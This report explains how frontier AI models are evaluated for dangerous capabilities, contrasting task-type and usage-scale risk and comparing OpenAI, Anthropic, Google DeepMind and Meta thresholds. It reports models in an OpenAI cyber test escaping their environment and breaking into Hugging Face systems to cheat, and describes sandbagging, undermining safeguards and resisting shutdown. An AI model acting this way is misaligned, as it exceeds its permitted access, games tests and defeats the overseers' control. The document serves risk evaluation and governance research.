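# Evaluating AI capabilities whose danger lies in the kind of task, not the amount of use

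## Danger from the kind of task and danger from the amount of use

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests what serious harm an AI model could cause or help a person cause. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. The main companies concentrate on biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and the automation of AI research. The results influence who may use a model and what safeguards are placed around it.

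Some of these harms grow with the amount of use, while others can follow from a single use. A fraudster who already sends deceptive emails can use a language model to write them with less effort, so he sends more. He could commit the same fraud before, and police and banks have dealt with it for decades, but the damage grows with the number of messages. Another person, with a little scientific training, might want to build a weapon that could kill thousands but be unable to do it with textbooks and the internet. If a model gets that person through the work once, a catastrophe may follow, even if nobody asks the model for the same help again.

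The field has no settled name for this difference, so this report uses two nonstandard labels. Type-dependent risk arises because a model makes a particular harmful task feasible for some actor, even once. Scale-dependent risk grows with how much people use a model for something harmful that was already possible.

### The evaluator's vocabulary

A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions, such as finding a flaw in a program when it has a code editor and an hour to work. Most capabilities are not dangerous. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gives a usable criterion in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026): a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Evaluators describe such a pathway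 in a threat model, which specifies an actor, a series of steps, and the harm they lead to. In the weapons case, the actor is the novice, the steps include obtaining and processing materials, and the harm is mass death. The bottleneck is the step that most limits whether the actor succeeds.

Uplift is how much using the model improves an actor's success compared with using the tools the actor already has. The comparison matters because a model may reproduce a published laboratory method perfectly and still give no uplift to anyone who can find the method with a search engine.

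A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. OpenAI, for example, sets two, High and Critical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, according to a METR count that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites.

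To compare a model with a threshold, an evaluator needs to know the best the model can do, and asking it a single plain question rarely shows this. Performance varies considerably with the wording of the prompt, the software tools available to the model, the time it has and the user's skill. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. If elicitation is poor, a model may fail a test that it is capable of passing.

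A task test checks whether a model, or a person using it, can complete a specified task. A dose-response test varies an amount, such as computing power, attempts or exposure, and measures how the effect changes with it. The name comes from toxicology, where researchers give rising doses of a substance and record the reaction. The same setup can serve for both tests. Anterola and colleagues draw on trials in a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Checking whether a model ever completes all 32 on a fixed budget of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) is a task test, while measuring how its success rate rises as testers enlarge the budget is a dose-response test. The rate had not levelled off at 100 million tokens.

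### A sum that separates the cases

A short formula from risk analysis shows where fraud and weapons part ways:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

"Expected" here means the average over many imaginary repetitions of the same year. Every figure in the table below is invented.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
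|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, at first | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $500 | $500,000 |
| Fraud, with cheaper messages | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | $500 | $5 million |
| Weapon, without the model | 10 | 0.01% | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Weapon, with the model | 10 | 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |

The two cases differ in which factor the model changes. In the fraud case, cheap text increases the number of attempts, so the harm rises tenfold although no single message has become more dangerous. In the weapons case, expert help raises a novice's chance of success, so the harm rises a hundredfold without any extra attempts. Because the calculation multiplies the two factors, a thousand attempts at the old odds would also have brought the weapons figure to $1 billion.

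This changes what an evaluator has to measure. A thousand successful frauds a year produce complaints and refunds that an investigator can count. If the messages succeed or fail independently of one another, chance alone would typically shift the yearly total by about 3 percent, so the investigator could see how losses grow with the number of messages. The weapons case provides no such record. With ten attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, about nine years in ten would pass without a success. At 0.01 percent, nearly all of them would, so a few years without a success would be consistent with either figure. By the time an evaluator could tell from the record which figure was right, the harm would probably have happened. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the chance of success beforehand, by finding out whether models and people can do the work.

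Evaluators cannot test the weapons task itself, and even if they could, a few dozen trials would be unlikely to reveal a 1 percent chance of success. Anterola and colleagues therefore split the task into stages, estimate the probability that an actor who has completed the earlier stages will complete the next one, and multiply these probabilities. Suppose an attack has five stages, four with a 40 percent chance of success and one with a 0.4 percent chance (these numbers are also invented). The chance of completing all five is about 0.01 percent. Raising the hardest stage to 40 percent increases the overall chance to about 1 percent, which accounts for the entire hundredfold jump in the table. Making one of the easier stages certain would multiply the overall chance by only 2.5.

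By this reasoning, a model could help a great deal with the planning and reading for a biological attack and still leave the overall chance of success low, as long as the physical stages stay hard. Anterola and colleagues add that when an actor has several alternative routes through a stage, only one has to work, so simply multiplying the chances of success at each stage understates the danger. For biological attacks, they give no figures for the number of attempts or the harm per success. They develop only the chance of success, which they call the critical parameter for setting thresholds.

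In real cases, AI seldom changes only one factor. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack and separated the ways AI might add to the risk from each. Their "volume uplift" is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, and their "efficacy uplift" is the same ratio for the chance of success. They also discuss "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims, but found no simple equation for it. They take logarithms to turn the product of the factors into a sum, so that each factor can be given a share of the increase. If the fraudster sends ten times as many messages and each is twice as likely to work, the harm rises twentyfold, and volume accounts for 77 percent of the rise on the logarithmic scale.

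Of the nine scenarios, phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal money or passwords, showed the largest overall uplift with the models of late 2025 and one of the two largest in volume, which fits the fraud example. But no single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the chance of success rose in seven of them, so the danger of even ordinary cybercrime does not come only from the amount of use. These numbers deserve little weight because language models playing security experts supplied most of the estimates, and in the one scenario that nine human experts also assessed, the humans put the increase in risk much higher. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative.

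Their definition of volume also complicates the sum, because it counts attacks by people who would never have tried without AI. If a model made the weapons task feasible for novices, more of them might try, and attempts might rise from ten a year to fifty. This would appear in the formula as a rise in attempts, even though it happened because novices became able to do the task. Someone who sees attempts rising still has to find out whether the same people are making more of them or new people have become able to try.

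### Threshold-crossing capabilities

The closest published wording is in Kevin Frazier's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at Texas Law, argued that governments should concentrate on "threshold-crossing capabilities", which let malicious actors do what was previously impossible or impractical. He contrasted these with "mere intensifications of familiar problems". He counts deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images and recordings of real people, among the familiar problems. They are easier to produce and more convincing than older misinformation, but he thinks existing law can deal with them after modest adjustment. In his view, biological weapons cross the threshold because AI could give small groups an ability that only advanced state programmes used to have. He puts autonomous cyber attacks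 and autonomous weapons in the same class, and his main worry about the weapons is the change in who can deploy them.

Frazier wants controls specific to the capabilities that cross the threshold. He would leave tutoring programs, scheduling software and the rest of what he calls "boring AI" under consumer protection and anti-discrimination law, which would spare small firms the cost of complying with broad AI rules.

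Frazier treats privacy as a borderline case. Privacy law largely rests on consent, so a company must ask before it collects certain data. But a model can infer depression from a person's language or pregnancy from a shopping history, combine records that reveal little individually, and predict an illness before the patient knows of it. Nobody consented to the collection of these facts, because they did not exist as data until a model inferred them. Frazier counts this as a breach of the threshold, but he grants that reasonable people might see only an intensification of existing problems, and he offers his framework as a guide rather than a rigid classification. He is right to grant this. The case also shows that novelty alone does not make a risk type-dependent, in the sense that one success may be enough for catastrophe. Inference of this sort may be new in kind, but one inference about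 one person is not a catastrophe, and the harm grows with the number of people profiled.

His policy conclusion also assumes that existing law can cope with familiar harms once AI has multiplied them. Anterola and colleagues estimated the extra cyber harm from public access to a model as able as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at $67.9 billion a year. About 73 percent of that came from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. They warn that this share reflects a modelling choice, because they fitted the separate kinds of attack to a worldwide total of $500 billion, itself uncertain between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They also did not count AI's help to defenders. Still, the estimate shows that familiar harms can be large. They also note that most of the total comes from many small incidents, none of them close to the single-incident catastrophe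 that California's AI safety law, SB-53, targets (more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage). Two risks with the same expected harm can therefore require different laws as well as different tests.

### Gates and ladders

Frazier asks what is new to the world, while Musheno, writing for CSIS, asks what has come within reach of a particular actor. He describes a gate as the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder up to it consists of the actor's money, expertise, materials, staff and access, and AI can supply missing rungs. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but a novice who reads the explanation still has no centrifuges and stays far below the gate. A state with engineers and a civilian nuclear industry starts much higher up, and the same explanation may help it more. A threat model therefore has to name the actor,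 because a capability can be type-dependent for one actor and a mere convenience for another.

The model itself may also be the actor. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Musheno interprets this as models climbing much of the cyber ladder without a person carrying out the steps.

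His gate closely matches the idea of type-dependent risk, but his full definition is wider. He calls a capability significantly dangerous if it expands who can achieve the harmful outcome, or if it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which people can achieve it. A capability that makes fraud cheaper could qualify on the second ground even if it doesn't enable anyone new to commit fraud.

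The difficulty of a task is separate from the severity of the harm it can lead to. Very hard tasks can lead to modest harm, and an easy one may lead to a disaster that few people want to cause. An evaluator with a limited budget must therefore estimate separately how much easier the model makes each task for a given actor and how much damage that actor could do by completing it.

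## Deciding which capabilities to test

Most large developers decide in advance which capabilities to test and publish the list in a safety framework. The framework also sets the level at which each capability calls for added safeguards and describes roughly what those safeguards must achieve. A company can test capabilities that its framework leaves out, but then it has no agreed level at which to hold a model back. The wording of these frameworks therefore determines much of what evaluators work on.

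OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually open about how the company chooses which capabilities to test. It covers three areas, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A capability belongs on the list if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The framework does not show how each capability scores against these criteria, so several of the examples that follow apply OpenAI's definitions to cases it has not ruled on.

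### OpenAI's five criteria

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm, and frontier AI (the most advanced models) makes that path possible. Help with biological weapons meets this criterion. OpenAI's tests divide making and using such a weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release, and testers can ask what a model contributes at each one. Autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, has not met the criterion so far. It comes closest to failing, because OpenAI considers the threat models for it too immature to track.

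A risk is measurable only if test results closely track the potential for harm. Finding flaws in software meets this criterion, because a tester can give a model a flawed program and check whether the attack it writes works. Nuclear weapons work doesn't meet it, and OpenAI stopped tracking that risk in 2025, explaining that much of the necessary expertise is secret and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. The barriers suggest that the risk is low, but the secrecy suggests only that it is hard to test. A grave danger can therefore fail this criterion just because the evaluator lacks a security clearance.

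OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Help with creating a new pathogen that spreads easily and kills many of those it infects could lead to harm on that scale, since OpenAI puts the possible toll in the millions. Writing ordinary phishing messages falls below the threshold, since even the extra cyber harm from one very able model, phishing included, comes to $67.9 billion a year by Anterola and colleagues' estimate.

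A capability meets the net-new criterion if it enables an outcome that people could not already bring about without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. Helping a novice create a known biological threat meets the criterion because the novice could not have done so before, but helping a state laboratory repeat its own past work does not. The baseline date is fixed because comparing each model only with the previous one could make each step look small even as the total increase became large.

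This criterion is looser than its name suggests. An outcome counts as new if existing tools could not achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Enabling a new threat actor is characteristic of risks that depend on the kind of task, but the scale and cost conditions also admit risks that depend on the amount of use. For example, sending ten million fraudulent messages for the former price of one million would count as net new, even though such messages have existed as long as email. To exclude such cases, OpenAI has to rely on another criterion, most likely severity.

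Finally, people must feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or have no feasible way to remedy it. The release of a contagious pathogen meets this criterion because nobody can reverse it. OpenAI argues that AI self-improvement does too, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and might be impossible to reverse. A chatbot that gradually makes some users emotionally dependent would not meet it, because the harm builds up over months and the developer can retrain or withdraw the model once it notices. OpenAI studies the emotional effects of its products, but outside this framework.

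Some capabilities that do not meet every criterion go onto a secondary list of Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests but sets no High or Critical threshold. The list includes nuclear and radiological work, autonomous replication, and long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It also includes two capabilities that matter mainly because they would weaken other protections. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. This could make a dangerous model look harmless, so OpenAI plans either to elicit the hidden performance or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capability. The other is undermining safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in the code meant to restrain the model.

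### High and Critical

Each tracked area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI defines High as a capability that significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. Critical means a real chance that the model opens a "qualitatively new" route to such harm, without a close precedent. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Under the framework, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The first framework, of December 2023, also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they had played no practical part in its decisions.

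In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its help enables a novice to create a known threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full production cycle without human intervention.

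A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. To reach Critical, it must either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel kind of attack given only a broad goal.

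Self-improvement is harder to picture as a harmful task. Here High means that the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. Critical again has two forms. The first is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The second is a model that brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is shortening the step from its model o1 to its model o3 to four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the old pace. OpenAI describes this second form as a lagging indicator. An evaluator could confirm it only after several months of acceleration, so the research agent is more useful as a warning.

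In OpenAI's biological thresholds, the danger at High already depends on the kind of task a model can help with, rather than the amount of use. OpenAI puts terrorism with a known pathogen under High because it is an existing route to harm, but a model at this level gives novices an ability they lacked. At Critical, the weapon is worse and the person contributes less. The general definitions suggest a different division, with High covering more of the same harm and Critical covering something new.

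### The announced rewrite

These definitions may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the rewrite as already in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical cyber level. OpenAI said the new framework would connect its safeguards across training and release, but it announced no change to the five criteria.

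OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework still in preparation, meant to codify the company's use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a particular activity. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI still uses the April 2025 text. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) repeats its definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies that definition to Astra, the first model the company has placed at this level. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it appears not to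 have done so.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It does not replace the older framework, but it also contains thresholds. Its upper two tiers for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the older framework's High and Critical levels. The middle cyber tier describes "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This matters for sorting the thresholds because it specifies an actor, which the High cyber level of 2025 does not.

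### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026), sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of weapons, so it resembles OpenAI's High threshold. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

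Anthropic has since reworded CB-2. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, the earlier text described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The threshold in version 3.3 is whether the model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. If the entry is accurate, though, a model that greatly speeds up a competent team, but still makes mistakes that a leading specialist would catch, might meet the old threshold but not the new one. Under the old wording, evaluators have to measure how much better a team does with the model, while under the new one it may be enough to compare the model with the specialists.

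Anthropic's threshold for AI research, like OpenAI's, includes a rate of progress, which in Anthropic's case is a doubling due to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1 of the policy partly to clarify this definition, after readers pointed out that it was ambiguous. A doubling is a lower bar than OpenAI's fivefold speed, but comparing the two numbers means little unless the companies measure progress in the same way.

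Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based mainly on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without added protection. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to frontierrisk's summary in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches one of these lower levels triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards, when the risk is significant but not yet critical.

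Google DeepMind added a lower level a year after OpenAI removed two. OpenAI's Low and Medium labels had led to no action, while Google DeepMind's new levels do, so the decisions conflict less than they seem to. A lower level is especially useful where ability rises quickly, because a company that starts preparing safeguards only when a model reaches the top level may have to either delay the release or release the model without them.

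Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in early 2025, starts with catastrophic outcomes and works out threat scenarios that could produce them. Meta then assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. OpenAI acknowledges that the framework influenced its own five criteria. The word "uniquely" comes close to describing risk that depends on the kind of task. But one of Meta's listed outcomes is widespread economic damage from long-running scams that criminals can carry out at scale, which is a clear case of risk that depends on the amount of use.

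If a rival has already released an equally capable model, a second model arguably enables nothing "uniquely". OpenAI avoids this argument when choosing what to test by comparing models with the tools of 2021, but a similar argument applies when it decides on safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements while leaving the capability threshold unchanged. To do so, it must confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

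### Sorting the thresholds

The table applies the two labels to the main thresholds. None of the companies sorts them this way, and a few placements are debatable.

| Threshold | Core of the definition | Sort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A novice can create a known threat | Type-dependent |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert can create a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a threat alone | Type-dependent |
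| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Mixed |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model alone can break into many well-defended systems, or carry out a novel attack from a broad goal | Type-dependent |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a capable engineer | Scale-dependent |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | An agent surpasses human research scientists, or progress runs at five times the pace of 2024 | Mixed |
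| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training get significant help with known weapons | Type-dependent |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can replace world-leading specialists on novel weapons | Type-dependent |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI doubles the rate of progress | Scale-dependent |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | The model can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause severe harm | Mixed |
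| Meta, weapons | The model uniquely enables a catastrophic attack | Type-dependent |
| Meta, fraud | The model uniquely enables very large losses through scams at scale | Scale-dependent |

The weapons thresholds are the clearest because they specify an actor and a task, so an evaluator can ask whether that actor can do that task. OpenAI does refer to quantity when it describes the risk behind its High biological level as an increase in both the likelihood and the frequency of attacks. But the frequency rises because more people have become able to attack.

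The labels fit AI research less neatly, since research is not in itself a harmful task. Thresholds that measure AI's help or the pace of research count as scale-dependent here because they describe more of the work researchers already do. But the concern behind them is still a change in kind, as OpenAI fears that progress could become too fast for people to notice new risks and keep control of the system.

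OpenAI's High cyber level is mixed for a more practical reason. OpenAI says the level is meant to catch models that would multiply the number of existing attacks, which is a danger that depends on scale. But the automation that lets a large criminal group run more attacks may also let a small one run its first, a possibility the legal document covers by referring to small organisations. OpenAI also warns that a model at this level that can act for long periods without direction might get past the company's own restraints, and so weaken its ability to control every other risk. A single breach could be enough to weaken that control.

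A single test at this level can show that a model completes a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network, but not how many more attacks would follow. That depends on the cost of each run, the number of willing attackers and the speed of defenders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, praises the structure of the 2025 text but expresses moderate worry about its thresholds, "especially for cyber". The High cyber threshold matters a great deal because it is the only High threshold at which OpenAI's table requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions.

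A company can also meet either half of the Critical self-improvement level without the other. It might reach five times the old pace with thousands of copies of an agent that is only as good as its human staff, because the copies work in parallel and never stop. Testing one agent against one scientist would not reveal this. Conversely, an agent might outdo every scientist at research while a shortage of computing power keeps the company below that pace. OpenAI joined the halves with "or", so either is sufficient to reach the level.

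### Harms that the criteria leave out

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five criteria. Slow harms fail on immediacy unless they are irreversible. Harms that affect many people slightly can fail on severity, and familiar ones can fail on novelty. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 text, Zvi Mowshowitz lists among his fundamental disagreements with OpenAI's thinking that the framework "only applies to specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". The criteria also exclude catastrophes that nobody has imagined, even sudden and enormous ones, because nobody can write a threat model for them. OpenAI's first framework had treated unknown dangers as a separate category to look for.

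The Research Categories partly address Mowshowitz's point. They include some capabilities that nobody can measure well yet, and OpenAI promises to review both lists periodically. The point still applies in a narrower form, because the research list also consists of named capabilities, and somebody at the company has to think of a danger before it can go on either list.

Persuasion is the most disputed exclusion. OpenAI began tracking it in 2023 and stopped in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle the risk through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour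 in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

One reason OpenAI gave was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Another was that many of the problems call for action by society as a whole, such as standards for labelling where content came from. The company was supporting such standards and related state laws, and would continue to investigate influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion covertly. More generally, OpenAI argues that a high bar lets it give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, while its other safety work deals with lesser harms. This argument has some merit, because a promise to halt development is easier to keep when it covers a few dangers than when it covers every way a model might be misused.

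OpenAI now includes harmful manipulation among the systemic risks in its newer legal document, with election interference as one example, but defines no tiers for it. The company says it is at an early stage in assessing such risks and thinks monitoring after release may address them better than testing beforehand. It still differs from Google DeepMind on whether a measured level of ability should trigger safeguards before anyone uses the model.

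If persuasion works like the fraud in the earlier example, OpenAI's argument is reasonable. A laboratory experiment may show that a model changes people's opinions, but it cannot show who will run a campaign, how many people will see it or what rival campaigns will do. Investigators who monitor use can at least count accounts and messages, and they can act on a campaign before it grows large.

Monitoring has two weaknesses, however. A company sees only what happens on its own service, so it learns little about campaigns that use another developer's model or a copy running on private computers. Monitoring can also detect a campaign too late. If investigators discover an operation a week after an election, closing the accounts won't undo the vote. Gradual persuasion of this kind might meet the last of OpenAI's criteria after all, because the harm would be irremediable once the result stood.

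The severity criterion is more questionable. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. An election decided by deception does not clearly count as any of these, so a political harm can fail the criterion however serious it is. OpenAI also cannot justify excluding persuasion just by saying that its harm grows with the amount of use, because it tracks cybersecurity and defines the High level there largely by the volume of existing attacks. It could reply that people can price the damage from cyber attacks and testers can simulate it. That would show that cyber harm is easier to measure, but it would leave open whether manipulation is less dangerous.

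Google DeepMind's level avoids this exclusion but is harder to evaluate. Evaluators have to decide which situations count as high-stakes, how large a change in belief counts as substantial, and how to use results from volunteers in an experiment to estimate severe harm in a population.

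## Turning a feared outcome into tasks that can be tested

OpenAI's High threshold in biology describes a novice creating a known threat, and no tester can let a novice try. An evaluator has to substitute smaller, safer tasks and explain why success at them would bring the feared outcome closer. The evaluator first specifies the outcome, the actor, and what the actor already has, then lists the steps from that starting point to the outcome. The next steps are to find the bottleneck, choose a task that tests it, and set the passing level before anyone runs the test.

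### From the outcome to the task

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the large AI developers in this industry body build their threat models. Analysts may begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that causes a financial crisis, and ask how a model might contribute to it. They may also begin with what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Forum says effective threat modelling usually combines the two, since analysts who start only from the model's skills tend to find just the harms those skills suggest, and those who start only from known catastrophes may miss a new route to harm. Analysts also need to define how severe the outcome must be. Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

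The next step is to specify the actor. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most developers' biosafety thresholds are slight variations on the idea that a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This idea includes an outcome, an actor and a comparison. The comparison is the least precise part, because the available resources keep changing. The Forum reports that in mid-2025, Anthropic's initial risk assessments used a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared its models with the tools and open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) available at the time. Under Microsoft's rule, a series of small gains can hide a large total, which is the problem OpenAI's 2021 baseline is meant to avoid. *A Methodology for Quantitative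 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also avoids this problem by using an actor with little or no AI as its baseline.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat modeling" implies a threat actor, which some AI risks lack. When the model itself is the actor, the resources it already has are its tools, its permissions and its access to other computers.

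*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through the procedure with a cyber example. The paper comes from Pattern Labs, a company that builds such tests, and it puts the decision that the results will inform ahead of everything else. In the example, a hypothetical official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluator can drop every nuclear scenario.

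The official also worries only about insiders, meaning developers who work at the infrastructure. Insiders can already program and know the systems, so a model that helps them write ordinary code or research the target from outside adds little. They are more likely to lack the ability to move from a machine they control to more important ones on the same network. Gekker and colleagues make this the critical capability and set the threshold at code that achieves such movement and causes damage 10 percent of the time. If the actor were an outsider, the list would also have included getting into the network.

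### Why one step can matter more than the average

Which tasks to test depends on how the chances of success at each step of an attack combine. If an attack has eight steps, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at another, the chance of completing the attack is the eight chances multiplied together. The figures in this table are invented.

| Chance of success at each step | Average over the steps | Chance of completing all eight |
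|---|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% at every step | 80% | 17% |
| 95% at every step | 95% | 66% |
| 95% at seven steps, 2% at one | 83% | 1.4% |
| 100% at seven steps, 2% at one | 88% | 2% |
| 95% at seven steps, 50% at one | 89% | 35% |

An actor with a 95 percent chance of success at each of seven steps and a 2 percent chance at the eighth has a higher average than one with 80 percent at every step, but is only one-twelfth as likely to complete the attack. If a model makes the first actor's seven easy steps certain, the average rises to 88 percent, but the chance of completing the attack rises only to 2 percent. If the model instead raises the hard step to 50 percent, the average rises to 89 percent and the chance of completing the attack rises to 35 percent, 25 times what it was without the model. An evaluator who looked only at average scores would see two nearly equal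 improvements.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites extensive research showing that AI systems can now support attackers at several steps of a typical cyber attack. This support lets new people complete an attack only if it helps with the step that was stopping them. Once a model gets them past that step, the next hardest step becomes the bottleneck, so evaluators have to identify the bottleneck again as models improve.

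Retries weaken a bottleneck. An actor with a 2 percent chance at the hard step who can make 35 independent tries has a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as if a model had raised the chance on a single try to 50 percent. Retries help more when the actor can repeat a failed step without starting over. With eight steps at 50 percent each, a second attempt at the whole attack raises the total chance only from 0.4 to 0.8 percent, while a second try at each step raises it to 10 percent and a third to 34 percent. Software attacks often allow retries at each step, since an attacker can easily rehearse on his own machine. A laboratory step may take weeks and use up scarce materials, and a novice may not notice that it has failed. Retries also help less when the failure has a lasting cause, because someone who misunderstands a method will probably fail in the same way again.

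Ignoring dependence between steps can understate the danger even more than ignoring retries. Suppose a chain has eight steps, and half of all actors are skilled and succeed at each step 90 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. A tester who pools them finds a 50 percent success rate at every step and calculates a 0.4 percent chance of completing the chain. The true figure for an actor chosen at random is about 22 percent, because the skilled half complete the chain about 43 percent of the time.

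The method of Anterola and colleagues avoids this error by estimating each step only for actors who have completed all the earlier ones. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts are asked to estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack given only success at the stage before it. In the invented example this would give about 12 percent, much better than 0.4 percent but still too low, because success at one earlier step reveals less about an actor's skill than success at all of them. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability, for example if a clumsy early step alerts the defenders and makes every later step harder.

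### Finding the bottleneck in real attacks

Evaluators rarely know the success rate at every step, so they look for other signs of difficulty. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked at how demanding each stage of an attack had been in the past. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, together with records of past incidents, and selected seven typical kinds of attack. They analysed these with the defence company Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain, whose seven stages run from studying the target to achieving the attacker's aim. To compare how demanding the stages had been, the team used detailed timelines of real breaches and experts' estimates. They treated stages that had traditionally taken a great deal of time, effort or knowledge as bottlenecks, and chose tests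 to match them.

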